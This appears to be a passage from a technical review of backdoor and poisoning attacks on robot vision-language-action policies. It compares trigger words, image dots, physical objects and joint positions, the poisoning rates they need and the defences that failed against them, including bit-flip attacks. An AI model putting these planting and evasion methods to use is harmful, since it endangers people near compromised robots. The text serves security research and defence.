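Every pairing falls between 89.1% and 90.3%. An attacker who guessed the wrong model would lose at most about one percentage point. For ACT, a trigger found with π0 did slightly better than one found with ACT itself.

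These uniform results could mean that a good trigger for one model is a good trigger for all. This would follow from the loss argument, because each victim learns its own response to whatever position the poisoned data contain. The results could also mean that almost any unfamiliar position would work, in which case the surrogate contributes little. Testing a randomly chosen position of the same size would distinguish these explanations, but the table doesn't include such a test. In a separate comparison, positions found by three other search methods scored 80 to 89%, against 88 to 92% for the paper's own method, so the exact position seems to matter a little.

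The fifteen results agree more closely than chance should allow. If each pairing had 500 trials and a true ASR of 90%, random variation alone would typically spread the results over four or five percentage points, but they span only 1.2. Getting a spread this small from testing alone would take roughly 7,000 trials per pairing, which is possible in simulation but a great deal of work on a real arm. The paper doesn't give the number of trials or the tasks behind the table.

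The table seems to come from a different set of experiments than the real-arm results, so it can't be read as a simple extension of them. ACT completes 85.0 to 85.6% of clean trials in this table, more than the unpoisoned ACT managed on any of the five real tasks. OpenVLA completes about 85%, well below the 91 to 93% it managed on the real arm when poisoned. These clean success rates are not enough to identify where the table's figures come from.

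It also uses SmolVLA and π0 as surrogates but not as targets. These two are likelier than most to be vulnerable to attack, because they are the only ones of the five policies that are pretrained VLAs with a joint-position input. The natural next test would be to search for a trigger that works on them.

### Defence tests and a use for data owners

*State Backdoor* tests three defences from work on image classifiers and vision-language models. Pruning up to 10% of the network left the ASR above 90% and reduced clean performance. Compressing the camera images to half quality left the ASR at 86% and also markedly reduced clean success. Semantic Shield, a training-time defence that steers a model's visual attention towards meaningful parts of the image, lowered the average ASR from 90.0% to 89.7%.

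The first two tests can't show much if the ASR is based on task failure. A defence that damages the policy makes it fail more often, with or without the trigger, so the ASR can stay high even if the backdoor is gone. Counting how often the robot still performs the planted reversed movement would be more informative.

*State Backdoor* attributes the failure of image defences to the trigger being in the joint readings. That is plausible, but it can't apply to an unmodified OpenVLA, where a trigger can only be in the images or the text. Yet the paper reports that Semantic Shield lowered OpenVLA's ASR by only 0.4 points. It also reports results for ACT and Diffusion Policy, which have no language input for such a defence to align with their images.

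Robot demonstrations are expensive to record, and their owners can use the same technique legitimately to check whether someone has trained on them without permission. The owner plants a harmless response to a secret starting position in the data, then starts a suspect robot from that position and several others to see which one triggers the response. In tests on the five real-arm datasets, the true position ranked first 97.3% of the time and in the top ten 99.7%. The probability of doing that well by guessing is about 10⁻¹⁴.

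This watermarking test is some of the best evidence that the policies learned one particular starting position. If every unusual starting position confused the policies in the same way, the secret one would not stand out from the other candidates. However, the paper doesn't report how far apart the candidates were or any tests on models that had never seen the watermarked data. A data owner would need those tests before accusing anyone, because a policy that never saw the data could happen to behave oddly from the secret position and produce a false match.

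The watermark remained detectable after light fine-tuning but weakened as training continued. Training a downloaded policy on clean data for long enough might therefore also weaken a malicious backdoor.

### An outside test on SmolVLA

In November 2026, Syeda and Elmahallawy published the nearest thing to an independent reproduction. They trained four earlier attacks into SmolVLA, using two public datasets from the SO-100, the predecessor of the SO-101. In one, the robot sorts cubes into boxes by colour, and in the other it puts a Lego brick into a box.

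| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR, sorting | ASR, pick and place | Clean frames that also gave the planted action, sorting / pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *State Backdoor* | 20% | 86% | 74% | 1% / 1% |
| *BadVLA* | 20% | 38% | 82% | 0% / 0% |
| TabVLA | 2% | 38% | 73% | 14% / 44% |
| *SilentDrift* | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% |

Syeda and Elmahallawy ran this test on recorded frames, without moving a robot. They added the trigger to 100 frames that the policy had not trained on, and counted a success when the first action the policy predicted was close enough to the planted action. This doesn't measure how often the task would fail, because a policy can output one wrong action and still recover. But because only the planted action counts, a high score is less likely to mean that the trigger merely disrupted the policy.

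That is useful support for *State Backdoor*. Its planted action appeared in 74 to 86% of triggered frames and 1% of clean ones, so SmolVLA had clearly learned to connect the joint readings with the reversed movement. But the poisoning rate was twice the original, and the trigger was easier to maintain. Syeda and Elmahallawy describe feeding the trigger state to the policy at every time step, regardless of the arm's actual position, and they appear to have used this method for *State Backdoor* as well as their own attack.

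A physical arm leaves its starting position as soon as it moves, so the backdoor has to keep working without the exact trigger. It might do so if the first wrong movements lead the arm into positions that occur only in poisoned demonstrations. The frame-by-frame test doesn't cover whether the backdoor persists in this way. Syeda and Elmahallawy also demonstrated the intended behaviour on another physical arm, but they scripted the movements instead of running a poisoned policy.

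The table doesn't rank the four attacks fairly. Two had ten times the poisoning rate of the others, because Syeda and Elmahallawy kept the 2% rate from the papers on TabVLA and *SilentDrift*. The test also looks only at the first action, so it can't properly measure *SilentDrift*'s slow drift. *BadVLA* was not designed to produce a particular action, and it is unclear what counted as a match for it.

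In TabVLA, the backdoored policy gave the planted action 73% of the time with the trigger present, but it also did so in 44% of clean frames, probably because a robot often has its gripper open in normal work. The trigger therefore added 29 percentage points on that dataset, and it added 24 on the other.

The scores also depend on the distance allowed for an attack to count as successful. The main test allowed 1.5 standard deviations of the actions. When Syeda and Elmahallawy varied this limit for one of their own attacks, the ASR rose from 44% at one standard deviation to 83% at two. The gap between their 74 to 86% for *State Backdoor* and the original 91% for SmolVLA is therefore little evidence that the attack got weaker.

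*BadVLA*'s two scores differ by 44 points even though the model, type of arm, poisoning rate and test were the same and only the dataset changed. In the original *State Backdoor* results, by contrast, the ASR varied by no more than nine points, whether across five models or across five tasks. Anyone who compares two models on a single dataset could easily mistake an effect of the data for an effect of the architecture.

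### Writing the joint positions into OpenVLA's prompt

Syeda and Elmahallawy also tried their own attacks on OpenVLA, which has no joint-position input. They wrote the starting position into the instruction as text, so the policy received the joint angles through the prompt instead of a separate input.

Unlike *State Backdoor*, their attacks require the robot to receive two or three cues together, such as a starting position and a particular word, or both of these and a pattern in the image. They poisoned 20% of the demonstrations in each LIBERO suite and again scored single predictions on recorded frames. The ASR ranged from 24% to 55%, compared with 43% to 79% for the same attacks on SmolVLA. It was lowest on the Long suite for all three attacks.

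They offer several reasons for the drop. They fine-tuned only a small set of added weights in OpenVLA but all the weights in SmolVLA, the LIBERO tasks are longer and more varied, and the substitute for a real joint-position input may be weak. All of these changed at once, along with the model and the robot, so the lower figures don't establish that OpenVLA resists backdoors better.

Syeda and Elmahallawy regard the successful experiment as a test of combined image and text triggers, because the model received both the state and the trigger word as text. They think it supports the claim that the general mechanism carries over to OpenVLA, but not the claim that a trigger in the joint positions does. An ordinary OpenVLA user's prompt contains no joint angles, so that user would not be exposed to this version of the attack.

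## Does it matter which input carries the trigger?

A trigger works only if it appears in an input the policy takes. ACT and Diffusion Policy take images and joint positions, OpenVLA takes images and an instruction, and SmolVLA and π0 take all three. Li and colleagues similarly sort training-time triggers into words, pixels, physical objects and robot states.

A policy may ignore some of the inputs it receives. Suppose that whenever a tin of soup appeared in the training scenes, the instruction was to put the soup in the basket. The image alone then identifies the task, and a policy that ignores the words can reach as low a loss as one that uses them. In LIBERO's Goal suite, by contrast, all ten tasks share the same objects in the same arrangement, so only the instruction tells them apart. A policy that has learned to ignore its instructions might also ignore a trigger word, which would make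 it safer than its list of inputs suggests.

### Images against words in DropVLA

The most direct comparison comes from DropVLA, the gripper-opening attack. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (not the Xu of *SilentDrift*) introduced it in October 2025 as *TabVLA*. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT, the OpenVLA variant with continuous actions, on LIBERO's Spatial suite.

In the poisoned demonstrations, they marked every time step in which the gripper was closed, using a coloured dot in the image, an extra word in the instruction, or both. At those steps, they changed the gripper command from closed to open and left the other six action values unchanged. In testing, the trigger appeared once the robot had lifted the object. The attack counted as a success only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds.

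| Demonstrations poisoned | ASR, image only | ASR, word only | ASR, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.67% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25% | 99.83% | 66.67% | 99.67% |
| 0.31% | 98.67% | 31.17% | 98.17% |

Each figure averages three training runs. The training set has 432 demonstrations, so the three poisoning rates correspond to about 22, five and one poisoned demonstrations. A single demonstration with a dot in it was enough to plant a backdoor that worked almost every time, and average clean success stayed above 95% throughout.

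At the two lower rates, no policy scored close to the word-only average. The standard deviations are 57 and 53 percentage points, which three scores between 0 and 100 can produce only if some are very high and others very low, so each run either learned the link between word and action or missed it. At 1.25%, two runs must have scored close to 100% and one close to zero. At 0.31%, one must have scored above 90% and the other two close to zero.

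It is unclear why the dot was so much more dependable than the word, since both were equally consistent. Perhaps the pretrained language model had already learned that an extra adverb doesn't change an instruction's meaning, while the image encoder had not learned to ignore a dot. Xu and colleagues found that all four kinds of wording they compared worked, but the dot was apparently in view every time, because the scores for their default word match those of the combined trigger rather than the word-only trigger. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well words work on their own.

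A policy trained on both cues together relied on the dot. Leaving out the dot cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 1%, while leaving out the word did not change it.

Image triggers were less effective when they were moved. Moving the dot to the centre of the picture cut the ASR to 0.5% for the image-only policy and 31% for the policy trained on both cues. Moving it to the bottom right-hand corner reduced the ASR much less.

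Xu and colleagues also took policies trained on the Spatial suite and ran them on Goal without further training. Among the trials in which the robot lifted something, the attack worked in 96% with the image trigger and 99% with both cues. With the word alone, it worked once in 138 trials. The word now appeared in instructions the policy had never seen, while the dot looks the same in any scene.

Xu and colleagues link the location problem to the attack's low success rate with π0-FAST on a real Franka arm (20% of 200 trials, with 4% of demonstrations poisoned). The trigger was a blue cube that stayed in one place on the table, but its position in the image shifted as the robot and camera moved. *AttackVLA* measured a much higher rate in simulation, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the trigger in simulation was a dot drawn into the image rather than a physical object.

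### A trigger word on SmolVLA

Bühler and Schutera published their test of a trigger word in July 2026. An SO-101 arm had to pick up a Lego brick from a random position and put it on a black square. They fine-tuned SmolVLA on 320 clean demonstrations, then further trained three copies, adding zero, one or three poisoned demonstrations.

Each poisoned demonstration had a made-up trigger word at the front of its instruction. The video was one still frame for the full 15 seconds, and every action was the same fixed joint position. Each policy then ran 30 trials with normal instructions and 90 with the trigger word at the front, middle or end.

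| Poisoned demonstrations added | Share of the total | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | 0.31% | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0.93% | about 50% | 0% |

With one poisoned demonstration, the robot succeeded in three of 30 trials (10.0%) with the word at the front, one of 30 (3.3%) with it in the middle and two of 30 (6.7%) with it at the end. With three poisoned demonstrations, it never succeeded, wherever the word was placed.

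An unfamiliar word cut the unpoisoned policy's success rate from about 50% to 27.8%, so roughly half of the drop seen with one poisoned demonstration would have happened without a backdoor.

A second measure distinguishes a policy that merely fails at its task from one that outputs the position planted by the attacker. Bühler and Schutera compared the policy's predicted joint positions with those in 80 clean demonstrations held back from training, and scored the match from 0 (the largest error in any condition) to 1 (the smallest). After one poisoned demonstration, the score was 0.94 with or without the trigger word, and the robot still headed for the brick but missed it. After three, the score fell to 0.17 when the word was present, because the policy had begun to output the planted position.

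This score also varied with the word's place in the sentence. It was 0.05 when the word was at the front, as in the poisoned demonstrations, and 0.27 when it was at the end. The planted behaviour therefore carried over to new placements, but less completely, which a success rate of zero doesn't show.

Clean behaviour seems intact. With thirty trials, a 50% success rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, too large to rule out a modest loss, but the clean trajectory score also stayed at about 0.94.

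### How far the two studies disagree

DropVLA's results suggest that words work poorly as triggers when few demonstrations are poisoned, yet three poisoned demonstrations were enough to backdoor SmolVLA. The poisoning rates were similar, with about one and five poisoned demonstrations for OpenVLA-OFT and one and three for SmolVLA, so they don't explain the difference.

Part of the disagreement comes from chance. With about one poisoned demonstration, neither study got a dependable backdoor. The trigger word had no effect in two of the three OpenVLA-OFT runs, and SmolVLA did not adopt the planted position. With a few more poisoned demonstrations, two of the three OpenVLA-OFT runs learned the word almost perfectly. Bühler and Schutera trained one policy at each ratio. If the chance of success is two in three, a single success is unsurprising, and another run might have failed.

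The scoring also differs. The SmolVLA test counts any failed trial as a successful attack, including failures that happened only because the word was unusual. DropVLA counts an attack as successful only if the robot takes one particular action within 0.05 seconds.

The planted behaviour looks like the most important of the real differences. Bühler and Schutera replaced all six joint values at every time step, whereas DropVLA changes one of seven action values, and only while the gripper is closed. If the gripper is closed for half of the demonstration, the attacker has altered one action value in fourteen, so learning the trigger lowers the training loss by much less than in Bühler and Schutera's attack.

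*TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) allows a cleaner test of this. The researchers planted four specific mistakes, using ordinary opening phrases in the instruction as triggers. They counted an attack as successful only when the robot made the chosen mistake close to the chosen spot. The table averages their results over the four LIBERO suites, for ordinary training on poisoned data. π0.5 is the successor to π0.

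| Policy and trigger | Closes gripper too early | Grasps in the wrong place | Opens gripper too early | Releases in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, image | 20.1% | 91.5% | 20.2% | 79.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, phrase | 6.0% | 82.0% | 0.6% | 84.2% |
| π0.5, phrase | 95.2% | 93.3% | 97.7% | 91.6% |

On OpenVLA-OFT, the ASR varied far more with the choice of mistake than with the choice between an image trigger and a phrase. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to how rarely the phrase affects the action. The phrase is in the instruction at every step, but in one of their examples only 23 actions differ from a normal demonstration. At the other steps the phrase doesn't help predict the action, so the policy may learn to ignore it. In the SmolVLA attack, the trigger word changes every action, so it helps predict the action at every step.

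DropVLA avoids this by inserting its word only at the steps where the action changes. In deployment, someone would have to edit the instruction while the robot was lifting. Liu and colleagues tested something closer to a spoken or typed command given once at the start.

The model also matters, since π0.5 learned all four mistakes from phrases. Liu and colleagues suggest that π0.5's action head is part of the reason, though the model differs from OpenVLA-OFT in other ways too. Like π0.5, SmolVLA generates actions by flow matching, so it may be vulnerable for the same reason, but nobody has trained SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT on the same poisoned demonstrations.

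The variety of instructions could also contribute. Bühler and Schutera's robot had a single task, so its instructions hardly varied and an unusual word stood out. OpenVLA-OFT had to distinguish ten tasks. That fits the failure of DropVLA's trigger word on the Goal suite, but no experiment has varied only the number of instructions.

### Physical objects as triggers

An attacker needs access to the robot's software to draw a dot into the camera image, but not to place an object on the table. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues tested a physical trigger in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (2025). In their attack, called GoBA, a data-only attacker contributes demonstrations with an extra object in the scene, a box with a toxic warning label. Whenever the box was present, the robot was meant to ignore its instruction, pick up the box and put it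 down on the right-hand side of the table.

People recorded the poisoned demonstrations by controlling the arm in the LIBERO simulator, and these demonstrations made up 10% of the training data. They had normal instructions, so the text didn't show that they were poisoned. Zhou and colleagues sorted the triggered trials into three levels: the robot touched nothing, it reached for the box but didn't finish the planted task, or it completed the task.

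| LIBERO suite | π0, clean success | π0, planted task completed | OpenVLA, clean success | OpenVLA, planted task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.5% | 95.1% | 86.0% | 57.9% |
| Object | 99.1% | 98.1% | 92.9% | 63.1% |
| Goal | 95.5% | 97.0% | 80.5% | 53.0% |
| Long | 87.3% | 97.9% | 58.9% | 59.6% |

The poisoned models' clean success rate was never more than 0.3 percentage points below that of the unpoisoned models, and was usually slightly higher. The planted behaviour is also too specific for confusion to explain.

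π0 completed the planted task in 97.0% of trials on average and OpenVLA in 58.4%. Most of that gap is clumsiness. If one adds the trials in which the robot went for the box and failed, the averages are about 100% for π0 and 96% for OpenVLA. Both policies noticed the trigger and acted on it almost every time, and OpenVLA then often fumbled the rest.

Tests with other objects support this. With a knife, which was hard to grasp, OpenVLA completed the planted task in 25.6% of trials and attempted it without finishing in another 59.0%.

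The size of the object made little difference. Zhou and colleagues varied the volume of a packet of cookies from a thousandth of the original (a tenth of the width) to more than three times the original, and completion stayed between 48% and 55%. Screening a dataset for large or conspicuous objects would therefore miss effective triggers. The trigger also doesn't have to be an added object, as the upside-down cup in *FlowHijack* showed.

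However, the policies learned a fairly exact appearance. With one exception, a policy trained on one size of packet didn't respond to the other sizes. Clutter also weakened the attack. Completion dropped by 35 percentage points when there were two more packets on the table, one of them close to the original.

### An object, a word or both

BackdoorVLA, the task-switching attack from *AttackVLA* (November 2025), normally uses an object and a word together as its trigger. To find out what each cue contributes, *AttackVLA* also trains policies with only one of them, again poisoning 4% of demonstrations. The table gives the ASR averaged over the four suites.

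| Model | Object only | Word only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 50% | 86% | 75% |
| SpatialVLA | 47% | 59% | 52% |
| π0-FAST | 42% | 55% | 48% |

The word worked better than the object in all twelve combinations of model and suite, which reverses DropVLA's ranking. On average, the word alone also worked better than the two cues together. *AttackVLA* suggests that the cues interfere with each other during learning. The individual scores are noisy, since π0-FAST's result for the same combined attack on the Object suite appears as 56.7% in one comparison and 43.3% in another. But noise alone is unlikely to explain the word's consistent advantage over the object.

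OpenVLA has the highest ASR for every kind of cue and the largest gap in favor of words. Much of that gap comes from the Goal suite, where its ASR is 100% for the word and 5.3% for the object. On the same suite, SpatialVLA's ASRs are 54.4% and 47.7%, and π0-FAST's are only 11.7% and 2.2%.

The planted behaviour may explain OpenVLA's result on Goal. All the tasks in that suite start from the same scene, and the policy chooses among them by reading the instruction. A trigger word that switches to another task does what instructions normally do, whereas a trigger object has to override the instruction. GoBA's box worked on Goal in 53% of trials on OpenVLA and 97% on π0, but GoBA planted the same task for every instruction and used a poisoning rate two and a half times as high. This account doesn't explain why π0-FAST resisted both cues.

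*AttackVLA* also reran DropVLA at a 4% poisoning rate, using a dot, a word or both as the trigger. Across the three models, the ASR averaged 88% for the dot, 95% for the word and 94% for both. The dot's average was lower mostly because it reached only 74% on SpatialVLA. These results agree with DropVLA's own at 5%, where words and images worked equally well. *TabVLA*'s claim that vision is the main attack surface therefore holds for OpenVLA-OFT when very few demonstrations are poisoned, but not in general.

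Raising the poisoning rate made BackdoorVLA more effective, but going beyond 4% helped little on OpenVLA and not at all on π0-FAST. As the rate rose from 2% to 4% and then 10%, the average ASR of the combined trigger went from 61% to 75% and 76% on OpenVLA, from 51% to 52% and 63% on SpatialVLA, and from 28% to 43% and 41% on π0-FAST. OpenVLA's ASR rose much more on the Long suite than on average, from 7.8% to 49.4%. *AttackVLA* notes that this suite has diverse tasks and limited demonstrations for them.

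### What an extra input adds

The third input that can carry the trigger is the robot's joint positions, which *State Backdoor* used. No experiment has planted the same behaviour in one policy through each of the three inputs separately, so they cannot be ranked fairly.

An added input gives an attacker another route. A policy that also reads text is still vulnerable to every trigger that worked through the camera, and to trigger words as well. But combining triggers across inputs doesn't make the attack stronger. DropVLA gained nothing from using two cues, and BackdoorVLA did worse with two than with the word alone. A policy without an instruction or joint-position input can be attacked in fewer ways, but all five policies need a camera, and a camera trigger alone is enough for an attack.

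The choice of input also determines who can set off the backdoor. If the trigger is an object, anyone who can put it on the table can set off the backdoor, and a common object may turn up there by accident. If the trigger is a word, it takes someone who gives the robot its instructions or can alter them. If it is a starting position, it takes someone who handles the arm.

Operators can restrict instructions to a fixed list and return the arm to the same position before each task, but they can't control everything the camera sees. A fixed list helps only if the trigger isn't on it, and the phrases Liu and colleagues used would look normal there.

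### Does ignoring the instruction protect a policy?

A policy that receives an instruction but mostly ignores it is much less protected against trigger words than ACT, which receives no instruction. The policy learned to ignore words because they didn't help it predict the recorded actions. In a poisoned dataset, the trigger word does help predict them, so training teaches the policy to respond to it.

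The results for OpenVLA-OFT support this. Policies that almost never opened the gripper early when given one trigger phrase did grasp in the wrong place 82% of the time when given another, so the instructions did affect their actions. When Liu and colleagues changed the training loss to reward the correct difference between the actions with and without the phrase, early opening rose from 0.6% to 98%. Only an attacker who controls training can change the loss, but the result shows that the phrase had failed because the training signal was weak, not because the policies couldn't use the words. With the same method, π0.5 on a real arm made the intended mistake in 93 to 100% of trials, depending on the task and the mistake.

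The SmolVLA experiment can't settle the question, because that policy was clearly using its instruction. Adding a meaningless word lowered the unpoisoned version's success rate by 22 percentage points, which would not have happened if the policy had been ignoring the text. Nobody seems to have run a proper test, which would first measure how much the success rate of each of several policies drops when its instruction is blanked out or swapped, and then backdoor them all with the same trigger word.

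If an attacker can only alter the data and poisons very few demonstrations, a word trigger might well be harder to plant in a policy that pays little attention to language. DropVLA's failed runs seem to fit this pattern. Even so, with about one poisoned demonstration in 432, one run in three learned the word, and the attacker could have used a dot as the trigger instead.

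## Does the way a model produces actions change how easily it is backdoored?

Liu and colleagues suspect that π0.5 learned its trigger phrases so easily partly because of its action head. The head could plausibly matter when a policy only partly recognises a trigger.

If the policy can always tell whether the trigger is present, every kind of head learns to output the planted action when it is. Suppose instead that the trigger is faint, and that among training examples the policy can't tell apart, 30% have the attacker's action and 70% the normal one. OpenVLA-OFT's regression head trains on absolute error, so it outputs the median, which is the normal action. OpenVLA picks the most probable token, which also gives the normal action. A diffusion or flow-matching head samples at random, so about 30% of its action chunks would be the attacker's. If the samples were independent, the chance of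 at least one attacker's chunk in ten would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

If the planted action has a 70% share, the regression and token heads output it every time, while a sampling head would produce ten planted chunks in a row only 3% of the time. On this reasoning, sampling heads would be easier to disrupt with a weak trigger but harder to steer through a long planted task. Nobody seems to have tested this.

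### One planted task in four models

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is the widest comparison of targeted backdoors across action heads. In it, the attacker controls training and redirects the robot to a different task. When a particular object, such as a cup, is on the table, the robot ignores its instruction, picks up the object and puts it in a place the attacker chose.

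Only 1% of the demonstrations show the planted task, or five of the 500 in LIBERO's Spatial suite. The attack counts as successful only if the robot lets go of the object and the object comes to rest in the right place. Huang and colleagues also trained models with two older attacks, GoBA and BackdoorVLA, at the same poisoning rate. The table shows averages over the four LIBERO suites, each with 500 triggered and 500 clean trials.

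| Model | Action head | Clean success, unpoisoned / poisoned by Huang and colleagues | Target success, Huang and colleagues | Target success, GoBA | Target success, BackdoorVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Discrete tokens | 76.5 / 72.2% | 75.3% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Direct regression | 97.1 / 93.2% | 79.0% | 17.2% | 16.8% |
| π0 | Flow matching | 94.2 / 91.1% | 78.3% | 13.3% | 17.9% |
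| π0.5 | Flow matching | 96.9 / 93.2% | 80.3% | 13.9% | 16.6% |

Unpoisoned models never carried out the planted task with the trigger in view, so ordinary confusion can't explain these results.

Huang and colleagues also tried the attack on a real arm running π0.5, with two poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. The robot completed the planted task in 46 of 80 triggered trials (57.5%), about as often as it completed its ordinary tasks in clean trials (48 of 80, or 60%).

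### Why rare poisoned examples lose out

In ordinary training, clean and poisoned demonstrations update the same weights. Let *g*_c and *g*_t be the gradients of the loss on clean and poisoned examples, and ρ the poisoned share. A small training step of size η then changes the poisoned loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{poisoned}} \approx -\eta\,\big[(1-\rho)\,\langle g_t, g_c\rangle + \rho\,\lVert g_t\rVert^2\big]$$

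The inner product ⟨*g*_t, *g*_c⟩ is negative when clean and poisoned examples push the weights in opposing directions. If ρ is 1%, both gradients have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.1, the bracket is −0.099 + 0.01 = −0.089, so the step makes the policy slightly worse at the planted behaviour. With the same ρ and angle, the step improves that behaviour only if the poisoned gradient is more than about ten times as long as the clean one.

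That can happen later in training, because the clean gradient shrinks as the policy learns its normal tasks, but training may stop before then. Huang and colleagues found that the gradients conflicted 68% of the time and had an average cosine similarity of −0.10 in shared training of OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial suite.

The method adds two small sets of weights to the model, one for clean demonstrations and one for poisoned ones. Both sets are active on every input, but each kind of example updates only its own set, so the far more numerous clean examples can't overwrite what the poisoned ones have taught. A correction to the poisoned updates limits the harm they do to normal behaviour. The attacker then merges both sets into the model. With this method, gradients conflicted only 38% of the time, and their average cosine similarity rose to +0.09.

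However, separate updates explain only part of the improvement. Most of it depended on finding a trigger object that the model already responded to strongly. Before training on the planted task, Huang and colleagues tuned the object's appearance, size and position to suit the particular model. On OpenVLA-OFT and the Spatial suite, the target success rate was 20.4% with separate updates and an untuned object, 68.8% with shared updates and a tuned object, and 86.4% with separate updates and a tuned object.

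The older attacks' low scores also need careful interpretation. For OpenVLA-OFT, Huang and colleagues started their own attack from a model that already performed the normal tasks well, but they started GoBA and BackdoorVLA from the original OpenVLA weights with a new action head and trained them for 50,000 steps. GoBA's clean success on the Long suite was only 58.2%, against 90.2% for their own attack, so the GoBA model may have needed more training.

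Even so, the older attacks did teach the models part of the planted task. On the Spatial suite, GoBA completed the planted task in 7.6% of trials, and another 49.8% failed after the robot had lifted the trigger object but before it let go, so the robot lifted the object in at least 57% of trials. With BackdoorVLA, 45% of trials failed after the robot had let go, when the object did not settle in the right place. Five demonstrations were enough to make OpenVLA-OFT reach for the object and often pick it up, but usually not enough to teach it the rest of the task.

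### What the small spread between models means

The four models' average target success rates lie within five percentage points of one another. Each average has a standard error of about one point from the trials alone, so OpenVLA's slightly lower average is probably not due only to chance in testing. But the model with the highest rate varies by suite. OpenVLA-OFT leads on Spatial with 86.4%, π0.5 leads on Object and Long with 86.8% and 71.4%, and OpenVLA leads on Goal with 82.4%.

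More importantly, Huang and colleagues tailored the attack to each model, tuning the object with that model's gradients and using its own loss. An attacker with full control can evidently reach a similar result with tokens, regression and flow matching. The results don't show how the heads would compare if they all learned from identical poisoned data, because the tuning may have compensated for differences between them.

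The tests of GoBA and BackdoorVLA come closer to holding the attack fixed, since every model learned the same planted movements with the same basic object. Among the three models with continuous actions, OpenVLA-OFT was slightly more vulnerable to GoBA, and π0 was slightly more vulnerable to BackdoorVLA. But every score was below 18%, so a real difference would have been hard to detect.

The models rank differently when judged by how often they fail their original task with the trigger in view. Huang and colleagues measured this and included unpoisoned models as a control, which most of the other studies lack. Relative to the unpoisoned model, the GoBA attack cut success by 91% on OpenVLA, 78% on OpenVLA-OFT, 71% on π0 and 72% on π0.5. All four attacks they tested disrupted OpenVLA the most, even though it was the worst at completing the planted task.

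In *AttackVLA*, π0-FAST was much harder to redirect than OpenVLA even though both output tokens, so OpenVLA's vulnerability should not be attributed to its tokens. Other possible reasons are that OpenVLA is the weakest of the four models at its normal tasks, predicts one action at a time, and receives neither joint positions nor a second camera image.

### Damaging a model is different from backdooring it

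The action head appears to matter far more in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, August 2026). Gao and colleagues corrupted the stored weights of finished models by changing chosen bits directly. This simulated the effect of Rowhammer, a fault in which repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows.

The models stored each weight as an eight-bit whole number multiplied by a scale factor. Flipping the leading bit of 5 turns it into −123, so a single flip can change a weight considerably. Gao and colleagues used gradients to find the most damaging bits.

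Three bit flips cut OpenVLA's success rate on the Spatial suite from 88% to 0%. OpenVLA-OFT failed after a single flip in its action head, while π0 needed about 100 flips and π0.5 about 300. OpenVLA still completed about 80% of trials after 300 random flips, so the damage depended heavily on which bits were flipped.

Flow matching may reduce some of the damage. When Gao and colleagues slightly changed π0's starting noise, the final action changed by only 16 to 38% as much. This is further evidence against the idea that the solver automatically amplifies early errors, although changing the noise differs from corrupting the velocity field. But the bit-flip counts also depend on the attack. An earlier version of the search needed about 1,000 flips to disable π0, ten times as many as the final version, and a better search might narrow the gap again. Gao and colleagues say their tests don't establish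 why the flow-matching models withstood more flips.

Even if these models are harder to sabotage, they may be just as easy to backdoor. Sabotage only has to make the robot fail, but a backdoor must also let it work normally when the trigger is absent. A flip that pushes every action to the left would therefore work as sabotage but not as a backdoor. A fragile model might even be harder to backdoor this way, because a careless change would disrupt its normal work and reveal the attack.

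Gao and colleagues tried to find flips that would affect OpenVLA only when a checkerboard pattern was in view, but after 10 to 30 flips the robot also failed every trial without the pattern.

Three months later, *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhao of the ACT paper) succeeded with other models and a different method. It planted an untargeted backdoor triggered by a red mug in OpenVLA-OFT and in GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia that uses flow matching. Each attack used 68 flips. Calculated with *BadVLA*'s formula, the ASR averaged 96% for OpenVLA-OFT and 95% for GR00T, and clean success fell by at most 1.5 percentage points on any suite.

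The flips were in layers that pass image information towards the action head, so the attack didn't depend much on how the two heads differ. Both models received 68 flips because that budget was fixed in advance, so the equal number doesn't show that they were equally easy to backdoor. On OpenVLA-OFT, fewer than 40 flips were enough to bring triggered success below 10%. Still, 68 flips were enough to put a working backdoor in both a regression model that one flip can disable and a flow-matching model.

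The number format of the weights also affects these counts. Zhao and colleagues found that 68 random bit flips made OpenVLA-OFT fail completely, while Gao and colleagues found that 300 did almost no harm. The first test used floating-point weights, where one flipped bit can make a weight enormous, and the second used eight-bit integers, where a flip can change a weight only by a limited amount.

Data poisoning has no comparable limit, since training can adjust millions of weights a little at a time. This fits the results of Huang and colleagues, whose attack worked about equally well on OpenVLA-OFT and the two π models, even though the number of flips needed to disable them differs a hundredfold.

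The two threats also need different defences. Protecting 3.1% of OpenVLA's weights from tampering kept its success rate at 60% after 100 flips aimed at the other weights, whereas protecting 14% of π0's action expert did not help. This kind of protection does not remove a backdoor that was already in the weights before release.

### Attacks on finished policies

None of these comparisons includes ACT or Diffusion Policy. The nearest substitute is research on adversarial attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained policy. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) introduced DP-Attacker, the first attack of this kind on Diffusion Policy.

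DP-Attacker can make a diffusion policy fail by altering its input images, although many researchers had expected the randomness and long chain of denoising steps in diffusion models to make them hard to attack. It avoids most of the chain by searching for image changes that make the network mispredict the noise in a single step. In simulation, adding one fixed, barely visible pattern to every image cut success from 92% to 10% at moving a can and from 92% to 4% at fitting a square nut over a peg. Random noise of similar strength did much less harm.

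Chen and colleagues concluded that the attack works on the image encoder, because it shifted the encoder's features much further than random noise did. This is reasonable, but the denoising network may also be vulnerable. Images reach that network only through the encoder, so any successful image attack has to change the encoder's output. The finding suggests that a diffusion head offers little protection when the features it receives are wrong. *BadVLA* exploits the same dependence on encoder features in VLAs.

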